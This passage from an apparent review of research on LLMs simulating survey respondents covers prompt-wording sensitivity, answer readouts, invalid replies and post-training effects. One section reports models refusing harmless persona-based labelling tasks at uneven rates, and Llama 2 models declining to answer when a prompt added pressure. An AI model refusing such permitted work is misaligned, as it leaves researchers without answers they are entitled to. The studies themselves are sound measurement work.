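*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separately tested the effects of repeating a question and of rewording it in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first set of value questions was the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how similar they are to each of 40 briefly described people on a six-point scale. The second set was 1,613 dilemmas with two possible actions, such as whether to talk to a son about his gaming or ban it until his homework is done.

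The models answered every question ten times with the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model changed its answer at least once.

| Model | Portraits | Actions in dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

Mistral kept only 21 percent of its answers to the portraits after small changes to the prompt, even though it looks like the most reliable model, as it did in Rupprecht and colleagues' test. Random guessing on a six-point scale would match about 17 percent. Three students who answered both the original portraits and their paraphrases gave the same answer 95 percent of the time, so the paraphrases meant the same thing to people.

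Mistral's two results are compatible because a model can give nearly the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer, just as consistently, to another. Repeating a prompt measures the randomness in how the model picks its words, not the effect of a new wording. Conversely, a model that answers at random will seem sensitive to wording unless the researcher first measures how much its answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

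GLM4-9B changed its answer on every portrait but on none of the dilemmas. The number of options explains much of this contrast. When Du and colleagues expanded the dilemmas from two options to six, GLM changed its choice of action in 58 percent of them. But Qwen's rate fell from 27 to 19 percent, so adding options doesn't make every model less stable.

In Llama-3-8B, the position of the options mattered most. When the team swapped the contents of the two options in a dilemma, the model kept its choice of action only 36 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. Llama favored the second option, and a model that always chose the second option would never keep its choice of action after a swap. When the labels changed from letters to numbers, Llama kept about 87 percent of its choices.

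Asking a model how sure it is won't reveal these problems. The four models mostly reported confidence of around 0.7 to 0.8, and their confidence was at most weakly related to how often they changed their answers (correlations between −0.36 and 0.30).

The ranking changed again when the models answered in free text, writing a few sentences about each portrait. Mistral took the same side in all ten replies for only 10 percent of the portraits, compared with 57.5 percent for GLM. The free-text test sorted replies into broad stances such as agreement or disagreement, so it ignored some of the small shifts that had made GLM look less consistent on the six-point scale. These broader categories should have made Mistral look more consistent too, so they can't explain its fall.

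Leaving out option labels, such as letters or numbers, may make a model's answers more consistent. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, gave eight open-weight models 1,235 opinion questions with reworded and reordered answer scales. When the order was random, instruct models were more consistent without labels. The team's explanation is that an option's label and its text can push a model toward different answers.

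### Introducing the person

Researchers can also introduce the same person in different ways. Lutz and colleagues compared three formats: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", and a short interview in which the person states their race and gender. In each format, they conveyed the traits through an ordinary description, a list of categories, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

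The choice of prompt format made only a modest difference to survey answers. In OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate of the five models tested, the interview format reduced the average distance from the real groups' opinions from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt named the traits. When the prompt used surnames instead, the distance stayed at 0.14 in all three formats.

The format mattered far more when the models described their personas in their own words. With English "Think of" prompts that named the ethnicity, OLMo-2-32B wrote 99 percent of its self-descriptions as Hispanic personas in a language other than English, compared with none in the interview format. Across the five models, using surnames and interviews also led to fewer words that set a group apart from white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas. But surnames can have unexpected effects, and some that are common among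 Black Americans produced French characters.

Lutz and colleagues wrote two phrasings of every template, and switching between them had no significant effect on how unevenly the models stereotyped different groups. This agrees with Schwager and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing the persona matters less than changing the format around it. Similarly, when Borah and colleagues compared five formats, shortening the prompt reduced the average error by more than a persona had for OLMo.

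### Playing a person or predicting one

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts that researchers often treat as interchangeable, although they ask for different things. The first tells the model where the user comes from ("I am from Egypt"). The second tells the model to answer as if it came from Egypt. The third asks, "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" A control prompt used the country's language but didn't mention the country.

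All four main models are large: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They answered 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of country and language. The team measured how far each answer was from the country's response distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted that distance from the distance for the model's default answer in English. Positive numbers in the table mean that the prompt brought the model's answers closer to those of people in that country.

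| Model | Language only | User from the country | Playing a person | Predicting a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best in three of the four models and made no difference in Claude. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better when predicting than when playing a person in all 13 country and language combinations, and Qwen did in 11. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 is doubtful because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction prompts, compared with 97 percent for GPT-5.4.

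Most of the gains came from a few subjects, especially religion, and from countries such as Jordan and Egypt, whose answers are far from the models' defaults. GPT-5.4's predictions for Great Britain, Canada and the United States improved little, and Qwen's got worse. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

The scores compare a single answer with a whole distribution, so even an ideal answer usually leaves a gap. If a country is evenly split between the two middle options of a four-point scale, the best single answer still leaves a gap of 0.17. The task wording is also a little confusing, because all the English prompts told the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if unsure, even when they asked for a prediction about someone else.

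Small models may not do better when asked to predict a person's answers than when asked to role-play that person. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three small models built for particular languages. The Arabic model Jais-2-8B scored 0.004 with role-play and −0.022 with prediction. The Russian model YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B fell from 0.020 to 0.010, and the Hindi model Airavata scored 0.031 both ways. However, these models differ from the large ones in training as well as size, and the study tested each one on only one to three countries.

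### Does the scoring method create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models, including four open-weight ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on the same questions in 12 prompt templates. They scored the replies in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options. In the other method, another language model read the full reply and judged whether it matched the correct answer.

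On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a model judged the written replies, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

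Such a difference can arise when a model is scored on its first token but gives its answer later. If it is about to write "The answer is B", the letter B has little probability as the first token, so comparing the letters' probabilities there may be a poor guide to its answer. One template might lead the model to begin with a letter and another with a sentence, which would change its measured accuracy even if its written answer stayed the same.

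The objection is relevant to survey research because Schwager and colleagues and Lutz and colleagues also read their answers from option probabilities, which can differ from what a model writes. But Qwen3-8B put only 0.1 percent of its probability on anything other than the option symbols, and its answers still moved by 0.626 steps on the Big Five. Replies that begin some other way therefore can't explain the sensitivity, at least in that model.

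A low figure of this kind doesn't rule out every misreading. With Roman numerals, the symbol for the lowest option is "I", which is also the first word of a reply such as "I agree". The method would count the probability of that word as "strongly disagree", not as probability outside the options. Letters have a similar problem, since a sentence can begin with "A". Some of the effect of option symbols may therefore be measurement error, but this can't explain the effect of instructions when the symbols stay the same.

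Studies of written answers also find that wording matters. Rupprecht and colleagues extracted the chosen option from generated text and found no errors in a sample they checked by hand. Du and colleagues also used written choices. Noise complicates Rupprecht and colleagues' results for the smallest models, but neither noise nor misread probabilities can explain why Llama-3.1-8B so strongly prefers the last option.

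The models Hua and colleagues tested may be more sensitive to prompt wording than the average scores suggest. Human annotators checked replies to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, with one model per benchmark. For 27 percent of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this happened for 48 percent. Such changes can cancel out in a model's overall accuracy. These percentages also exclude switches from one wrong answer to another, whereas in a survey every switch between options matters.

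Test questions also have correct answers, which a capable model can reach from many wordings. A question about confidence in the police has no correct answer, so its wording may have more influence on the reply. A judge could still work out which option a rambling reply means, but it couldn't remove a real change from "agree" to "disagree".

Hua and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt the exact size of sensitivity measured from option probabilities, especially when it comes from a change of symbols or format. Schwager and colleagues' experiment does not show whether artifacts would still have a larger effect than personas if the models wrote their answers. Repeating it with the same prompts and sampled replies would answer that, if each prompt were run often enough to separate the effect of wording from noise.

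## What do refusals and unreadable answers do to the results?

Before researchers score a model, they have to match each reply to one of the survey's answer options. Some replies don't fit any option, and others conflict with the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The table shows four common problems, using a question with options 1 to 4 as an example.

| Problem | Example | Effect if researchers score the written reply | Effect if they score option probabilities |
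|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "As an AI, I don't have opinions." | Usually drops out | Enters the data as an opinion |
| Broken format | A list of probabilities that breaks off halfway | Drops out unless the software repairs it | Goes unnoticed |
| Answer outside the scale | "5" | Drops out | Goes unnoticed |
| Contradiction | The model writes "2" but gave "3" the highest probability | Counts as 2 | Counts as 3 |

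Scoring by option probabilities always produces an answer, because it rescales the probabilities of the four symbols, however small they are. Researchers who score written replies need a parser, a program that finds the chosen option, and parsers differ in which replies they accept.

Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, used a strict parser. They asked for three numbers in a fixed format and rejected a correct list if the model added any other text. They counted refusals, malformed replies, values outside the scale, technical failures and uses of the "prefer not to say" option separately. The parser in *When Synthetic Users Fail* is more tolerant and takes the first standalone capital letter that matches an option. It correctly reads "The answer is B" as B, but it would misread "A person like this would choose C" as A.

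### When most of the answers disappear

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng tested two Claude and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS). Each prompt described a real respondent by five to seven traits, such as age, education and country. They used about 100 respondents per question and ran each prompt in two versions, one asking for a single answer and the other for a probability for each option in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

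They compared the language models with four simple predictors, fitted to half of the human respondents and tested on people from the other half. One always gave the most common answer to the question. Another, a lookup table, gave the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The other two were standard statistical models, a logistic regression and a random forest. The table shows the share of individuals' answers that each language model matched, leaving out invalid replies.

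| | GSS, single answer | GSS, distribution | WVS, single answer | WVS, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.170 | 0.269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.563 | 0.589 | 0.236 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.509 | 0.179 | 0.182 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.569 | 0.582 | 0.249 | 0.267 |
| Lookup table | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.388 | 0.388 |

No model beat the lookup table, and the logistic regression did even better on the GSS, at 0.622. This comparison is demanding because the lookup table learned from thousands of human answers to the same questions, which a researcher who wants to replace a survey doesn't have. The models reproduced the overall response distributions much better than individuals' answers, especially when the prompt asked for a distribution.

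Asked for a distribution on the WVS, Llama-3.1-8B gave invalid output 85 percent of the time, which left 440 usable replies out of 2,916. Llama-3.3-70B and Sonnet gave no invalid output. Llama-3.1-8B got about 80 of its 440 usable replies right, which is an accuracy of 0.18. If every invalid reply counts as a failure, it got 80 of 2,916 right, or 0.03. In general,

accuracy counting failures = accuracy on valid replies × share of valid replies.

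The same correction lowers Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSS distributions from 0.51 to 0.22, because 57 percent of those replies were invalid. It lowers Haiku's accuracy on WVS distributions from 0.27 to 0.16.

The figure of 0.03 is the chance that a request to Llama-3.1-8B produces a usable and correct answer, which matters to anyone who plans to use the model this way. It doesn't measure how well the model would have predicted people if all its replies had been readable. The missing replies could in principle all have been right, so that accuracy could lie anywhere between 0.03 and 0.88, a wider range than the bounds of 0.03 and 0.18 that Chen, Zhu and Zheng give.

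The 85 percent figure counts both refusals and broken formats, because the parser puts them in one category. Format is the likelier cause, since the same model gave usable single answers about the same people. The team also limited replies to 100 tokens. Ten options with their probabilities take up much of that, so an introductory sentence could cut the reply off before the JSON is complete. The GSS questions have at most four options, though, so length can't explain all the failures.

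### The stereotyping index

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also measured how strongly a person's group predicts the answer. They used η² (eta-squared), the share of the variation in answers that goes with group membership:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

stereotyping index = η² in the model's answers − η² in people's answers

Variation here means the sum of squared distances from the overall average. Suppose two groups with two members each answer a question on a four-point scale:

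| | Group A | Group B | Variation between groups | Total variation | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Model | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The index is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, even though the model gets both group averages exactly right. So a positive index can mean that the model's answers vary too little within groups, that the gaps between groups are too wide, or both.

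The next table gives the median index over all pairs of a question and a grouping, such as confidence in banks by political views. It leaves out the three results that are based on many invalid replies.

| | GSS, single answer | GSS, distribution | WVS, single answer | WVS, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.048 | +0.059 | +0.087 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.081 | +0.104 | +0.107 | +0.103 |
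| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.026 | – | +0.030 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.051 | +0.031 | +0.136 | +0.054 |

All the medians are positive, and the small Llama has the lowest single-answer scores in both surveys. The most extreme case is confidence in banks, where political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' answers but up to 67 percent in a model's. Part of the problem is wider gaps between groups. When Sonnet gave single answers, its median gap was 2.3 times the human one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. The GSS medians come from only three questions, because the index needs answers with a natural order.

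Invalid replies left only one question-group pair for Llama-3.1-8B's distribution answers on the WVS, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this set of results effectively unusable. The median index of +0.376 therefore comes from a single pair. It is by far the highest in the study and more than ten times the model's single-answer score, which covers 32 pairs.

Small samples also inflate η². If answers were unrelated to group membership, n answers from k groups would still give an average η² of (k − 1)/(n − 1). The 440 usable replies average about 28 per question, so five groups would give an η² of about 4/27, or 0.15, by chance. The human η² has almost no such inflation because it comes from the full survey, and the paper mentions no correction for the difference.

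Even the complete results have some of this bias. With five groups and 91 respondents, the chance level is 0.04, which is higher than both of the small Llama's scores in the table. The bias can't account for the result on banks, or for the higher scores of Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B on the same respondents.

### Do some personas cause more refusals?

Dropping refusals is most harmful when they are more common for some personas than for others. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in 16 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each of their 15 personas named one trait, such as "a Black person" or "a transgender woman". The models had to say whether that person would find a text offensive, whether they would find it polite, or how they would judge the logical relation between two sentences. These are labelling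 tasks rather than survey questions, and all the requests were harmless.

The average refusal rate was 14.7 percent for offensiveness, 5.6 percent for politeness and 1.4 percent for logic. Across models and tasks, it was highest for the Black (14.7 percent) and White (12.3 percent) personas, and lowest for the able-bodied (4.2 percent) and male (4.3 percent) personas.

The team wrote nine versions of each prompt. Three left the form of the reply open, three asked for only the label, and three also required the model to pick an option. The table shows refusal rates for offensiveness in the models that refused most. The last column gives the combined rate for the six stricter prompts, calculated from the other figures and the number of prompts of each kind.

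| Model | No persona | Persona, all prompts | Persona, open prompts | Persona, stricter prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | – | 76.5% | 60.9% | 84% |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.0% | 87.4% | 74.3% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 23.5% | 54.6% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0% | 17.3% | 52.0% | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | under 1% | 13.2% | 39.7% | under 1% |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models refuse more when the prompt doesn't force an answer. That is true of the last three models, but the two Llama 2 models refused more under the stricter prompts.

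Some of the counted refusals may be ordinary answers. The team's software counted a reply as a refusal if it began with certain phrases, including "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "No,". Two of the three open prompts ask whether a person matching the persona would classify the text as offensive or not offensive, so a reply like "No, a Muslim person would probably not find this offensive" would count as a refusal. Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma-2-9B show almost no refusals when they may give only a label, or when the prompt has no persona and just asks for a classification, but replies like this are unlikely in those conditions. The team didn't check the counts by hand, so the effect of personas on these two models is uncertain.

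The researchers scored each factor by how far the refusal rate moves, on average, when that factor is held fixed. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. These scores rank the factors but don't show what share of the refusals each one caused. In a regression that held the other factors constant, the odds of refusal were about 14 times as high for the Black persona as for the atheist one. Changing the wording multiplied the odds by at most about seven, and changing the task from logic to offensiveness multiplied them by about 64.

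Newer models in the study mostly refused less. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B almost never refused, although Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. When models rarely refuse, replies in the wrong format may be a bigger problem for a persona study, and how often they occur can also depend on the persona. In the loneliness study, 99 percent of all replies were valid, but only 85 percent were valid when DeepSeek V4 Flash answered as an older adult under one of the three introductions. Several of the rejected replies contained low loneliness scores, so dropping them makes older people look lonelier, though probably only slightly, because DeepSeek's averages for this group were already near the bottom of the scale. Li and colleagues kept these estimates but did not report confidence intervals for them.

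### Choosing a readout

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that written answers and option probabilities can disagree. They gave 414 opinion questions to six instruct models and compared each written answer with the option that had the highest first-token probability. The two differed in 66 percent of cases for Llama-2-7B and 13 percent for Llama-2-70B. Refusals caused much, but not all, of the disagreement.

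An example in the prompt could also distort the probabilities. When the example ended in "Answer: C", C was Llama-2-70B's most probable first token about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. Reordering the options changed the written answers less than the first-token choices. However, a model that refuses every time looks perfectly consistent if refusal counts as an answer, and Llama-2-7B refused about half the questions.

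Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three ways of reading a model's answers to 206 WVS questions, mostly in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The first used the probability of the option's letter, the second used the probability of the whole answer (such as "A. Strongly agree"), and the third used ten written replies. The second method was the most stable when the team changed the prompt style or the order and labels of the options.

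Some of that stability comes from the formula, which averages the probability over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and is then certain of the three tokens that follow either letter. The scores are 0.9^(1/4) = 0.97 and 0.1^(1/4) = 0.56, which rescale to 63 and 37 percent. The formula pulls the options' scores closer together, which leaves less room for the distribution to change. This flattening doesn't explain all of the stability, because the top answer also changed less often in several models.

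Naming a country in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to those of its people under nearly every combination of model and readout. The letter readout usually showed the largest improvement, while the written answers of some models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, barely improved. The treatment of unreadable text could contribute to this. Shen and colleagues divided any reply without a valid option equally among all the options. If a share u of the replies is unreadable both with and without the persona, then

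measured movement = (1 − u) × movement in the readable replies.

With 30 percent unreadable replies, a movement of one scale step would appear as 0.7 steps.

None of the three readouts correlated strongly with how the models rated actions in everyday situations involving the same values. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. A model's survey answers may therefore reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere, however carefully researchers extract them.

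*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of readouts for simulating people, testing eight of them on ten open-weight models with 32 million simulated answers. Reading the first token was among the weakest methods, especially in small models, partly because it gave more invalid answers. Restricting what the model could write, by blocking every token that would break the required format or name an option that doesn't exist, worked better. Having the model write out a probability for every option under such a restriction matched groups' response distributions best. This method should prevent most of the format failures that ruined Llama-3.1-8B's distributions in the study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng.

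The gains were much larger for predicting German votes, with nine or ten options, than for seven American attitude questions on a five-point scale. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, restricting the choice raised agreement between differently formatted versions of a question from 0.23 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters remained erratic, with agreement of only 0.18 using the restriction and 0.34 using the first token. Those averages exclude runs with more than 10 percent invalid answers, so the first-token figure may reflect only the better first-token runs.

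### What forced choice gains and hides

Restricting the output is the strictest way to force a choice, but researchers also do it through prompts. In early 2024, Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, and found that ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. They then gave the test's 62 propositions to ten models without any such instruction. Mistral-7B v0.1 chose an option 76 percent of the time, Llama-2-13B 45 percent and Llama-2-7B 6.5 percent. Zephyr, a model based on Mistral, and three of the four OpenAI models never chose one.

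Most of the invalid replies contained arguments. In a sample of 100, 95 stated that the model couldn't express an opinion, but 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 for one side. Only six were plain refusals. Forcing a choice therefore turned many balanced replies into agreement or disagreement.

Forcing also worked unevenly, so the same prompt can produce complete data for one model and almost none for another. When told to pick an option, Mistral-7B v0.1 always complied, while GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt added "or I will lose my job".

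The team also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B v0.1 to write about each proposition, for example in a blog post, and to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition. Random variation would have produced switches in both directions, so the format must have influenced the answers. The experiment can't show whether the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement or the writing task encouraged disagreement. These models date from 2023, and current ones may answer more readily, but a forced answer still can't show whether a model would have taken a side without being told to.

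Forced choice helps persona research by keeping every simulated respondent in the sample, so refusals can't make one group's answers less complete than another's. If the aim is to predict which option a person would choose, a model's refusal to give its own opinion is irrelevant.

But people skip questions too. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), about 13 percent of human respondents gave no substantive answer on each of eight policy questions, while the simulated sample had no missing answers. Including the human nonresponse hardly changed which groups and questions the model reproduced best. The rank correlation between the results with and without it was 0.90. Still, researchers could not use the simulation to find out which questions respondents will avoid.

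Removing the questions that models refuse creates a different gap. The main analysis in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) leaves out questions from the European Social Survey that at least one model refused completely. The omitted questions include the two that people skipped most often, which ask where respondents place themselves between left and right and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. The models may therefore perform better or worse on the remaining questions than they would on the most sensitive subjects.

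Researchers also disagree about how much missing output is acceptable. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) requires at least 10 percent valid simulated answers per question, though all its questions met this minimum. Ahnert and colleagues exclude runs with more than 10 percent invalid answers from most of their analyses. Llama-3.1-8B's WVS distributions, with 15 percent valid output overall, would meet a 10 percent minimum, but their 85 percent invalid output is far above Ahnert and colleagues' limit.

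An explicit "prefer not to say" option, which Li and colleagues kept from the human questionnaire, lets a model decline in a way the parser can count. But a model might choose such an option because of its position in the list, as Llama-3.1-8B may have done with "don't know", so researchers also need to vary that position.

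## What part does training play?

Developers pretrain a base model on a huge collection of text, then post-train it to make an instruct model. Researchers sometimes fine-tune the finished model on a smaller dataset. Any of these stages could change how a model responds to a persona, and the best evidence comes from changing one stage while keeping the others the same.

### Base and instruct versions of the same models

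Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 series, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models were 11 matched pairs of base and instruct models, plus one instruct model without a base version.

The models rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were, each on a five-point scale. The human ratings came from 971 annotators whose gender, age, race and education were known. For each text and demographic group, the team measured how similar the model's option probabilities were to the group's ratings, using the same 0-to-1 score as Santurkar and colleagues. They then subtracted the score without a profile from the score with one, using prompts that differed only in the lines describing the person.

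A profile of one or two traits raised the average similarity of 10 of the 11 base models. It raised the average for only 5 of the 12 instruct models, left it unchanged for 2 and lowered it for the other 5.

The average effect of profiles on instruct models was close to zero, but it varied by group. Profiles moved these models closer to White annotators and men, and further from Asian annotators, women and especially Black annotators. Telling an instruct model that it was Black lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.033 (95 percent interval 0.020 to 0.048), or about an eighth of a scale step. On offensiveness alone, similarity fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.035 for both Asian annotators and women. The profile of a Black woman produced the largest drop, 0.087. In base models, profiles raised average similarity for every group.

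Larger instruct models matched the annotators better overall, with a correlation of 0.85 between similarity and the logarithm of model size. But across all 23 models, size was almost uncorrelated with how much a profile helped (r = 0.016). Refusals can't explain the results either, because the five option letters received at least 99.7 percent of the next-token probability in every instruct model.

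### Does the scoring favor base models?

Instruct models concentrate their probability on particular answers much more than base models do. On a scale from 0 (all the probability on one option) to 1 (probability spread evenly), the instruct models averaged 0.274 and the base models 0.919. A nearly even distribution overlaps with almost any set of human ratings, so a profile might raise a base model's score just by changing that distribution slightly.

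To rule this out, Occhipinti and colleagues also counted how often the model's most likely option was the group's most common rating. The spread of the other probabilities doesn't affect this measure. Base models gained 0.032 on average, and the gain was again positive in 10 of 11 models. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.014 gain on the similarity score because the units differ, but the gain on this measure shows that flat distributions weren't the cause. The average effect on instruct models stayed near zero.

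The human ratings have a similar problem. Each text had only about six, and many had just one from a Black or Asian annotator. A single rating can't show how a group is divided. With so few ratings, a model that always gives a small group's most common answer tends to score higher than one that reproduces the group's real split, as also happens with scores for matching individuals.

By default, without a profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in instruct models. When the team kept only one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank in both types of model. The base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed, but every instruct model still matched White annotators better than Black ones.

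### Stereotypes and a general push

Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the losses to stereotypes. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each group's average was from the average of all annotators. They then compared that distance with how far the group's profile moved the models' ratings. If a profile reproduced the real difference, the two distances would be about equal. The table shows the results for offensiveness.

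| Group | Annotators' difference from average | Shift in instruct models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |

Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 above the average, but the Black profile raised instruct models' ratings by 0.080, about 50 percent more than the human difference. Women rated the comments almost the same as everyone else, yet the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

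Overshooting can't fully explain the loss of similarity. If a model's default matched the average of all annotators, a rise of 0.080 would bring it closer to Black annotators' average, from 0.052 below to 0.028 above. Similarity instead fell by 0.074, almost as much as the ratings rose, which suggests that most of the movement was away from Black annotators' ratings. That would happen if instruct models already rated many of the comments as more offensive than Black annotators did.

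The politeness results also suggest that the models' starting point matters. By default, the models gave the emails an average politeness of 0.38, compared with 0.58 from people. Profiles that raised politeness ratings more tended to improve accuracy more (r = 0.75), while higher offensiveness ratings went with lower accuracy (r = −0.93). Yet only 5 of 11 profiles moved politeness ratings in the same direction as the group's actual difference from the average. A persona can therefore improve accuracy by correcting a general error, even if the model has learned nothing about the group.

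Comparing two profiles cancels out any shift in the ratings that both produce. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.070 higher than White annotators'. Changing the profile from White to Black raised base models' ratings by 0.075, close to the real difference, and instruct models' by 0.106, which overstated it by about half. But base models weren't consistently better. Black annotators rated the emails as more polite than White annotators did, by 0.029, while changing the profile from White to Black lowered the politeness ratings of both kinds of model.

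The template also affected which groups seemed to benefit. When the team repeated the test with an interview in which the annotator stated the traits in the first person, profiles reduced instruct models' accuracy for all 16 groups, including White annotators and men. They still improved base models' accuracy for all 16. It is therefore more certain that profiles make instruct models represent Black annotators worse than that they make them represent White annotators better.

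### What comparing released models can't separate

A base and an instruct model from the same developer share their pretraining, so post-training is a likely cause of these differences. But the instruct models received the prompts in their chat template and the base models received plain text, so the format may also have contributed. Post-training also combines several methods and datasets, and this comparison can't separate their effects. Its effect also varies between models. On questions about local customs, it moved the models tested by Borah and colleagues in different directions.

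In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) separated the effect of training from that of prompt format in a different setting. They used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 human decisions in repeated games such as bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. When both models in a pair received the same format, whether plain text or the chat template, the base model still predicted better about five times as often as the post-trained one, so the difference must lie mainly in the weights.

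The result reversed in simpler tasks. Post-trained models won four times as often in games played only once, and about twice as often when predicting choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues infer that post-training teaches models the behavior people approve of, which is a poor guide once players start to bluff or retaliate, but they didn't vary the training data to test this. It's also unclear how the finding applies to surveys, where each question usually stands alone, as in the simpler tasks.

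### Changing the mix of opinions

The opinions in post-training data can affect a model's default answers out of proportion to their share of the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, demonstrated this by controlling the mix. They started from three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used Pew survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They made 11 training sets, in which the share of examples with one group's answer rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They then scored each model:

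agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2).

A model that reproduced a 70–30 mix would score 0.7. The trained models generally scored higher, and when the second group had the majority, they exaggerated its share instead. Some exaggeration is inevitable if only the top answer counts, because a model that gives one view a probability of 0.7 will always have that view as its top answer. But the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues scored the full response distributions. The preference also extended, more weakly, to questions the training didn't cover. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the training mix.

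The training method mattered more than the choice of model or demographic trait. Every model first went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Some then went through direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Others went through a form of reinforcement learning that rewards some of the model's own answers, or through both. Training that ended with reinforcement learning exaggerated the imbalance least.

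An existing preference could be hard to remove. In Llama-3.1-8B, another round of supervised fine-tuning restored the balance when the training mix was between 40–60 and 60–40, but a balanced round of preference optimization left the model close to where it had started.

Small models can also pick up a preference from data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues used versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each favoring one of two groups, as teachers. They had the teachers answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained students on these answers, using models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. In every condition, students whose teachers favored different groups differed on opinion questions in the same direction as their teachers. This matters because developers often train small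 models on the output of larger ones.

These experiments show that post-training data can set a model's default answers. None of them used persona prompts, so they don't show how the data changes a persona's effect on those answers.

### Training on a country's survey answers

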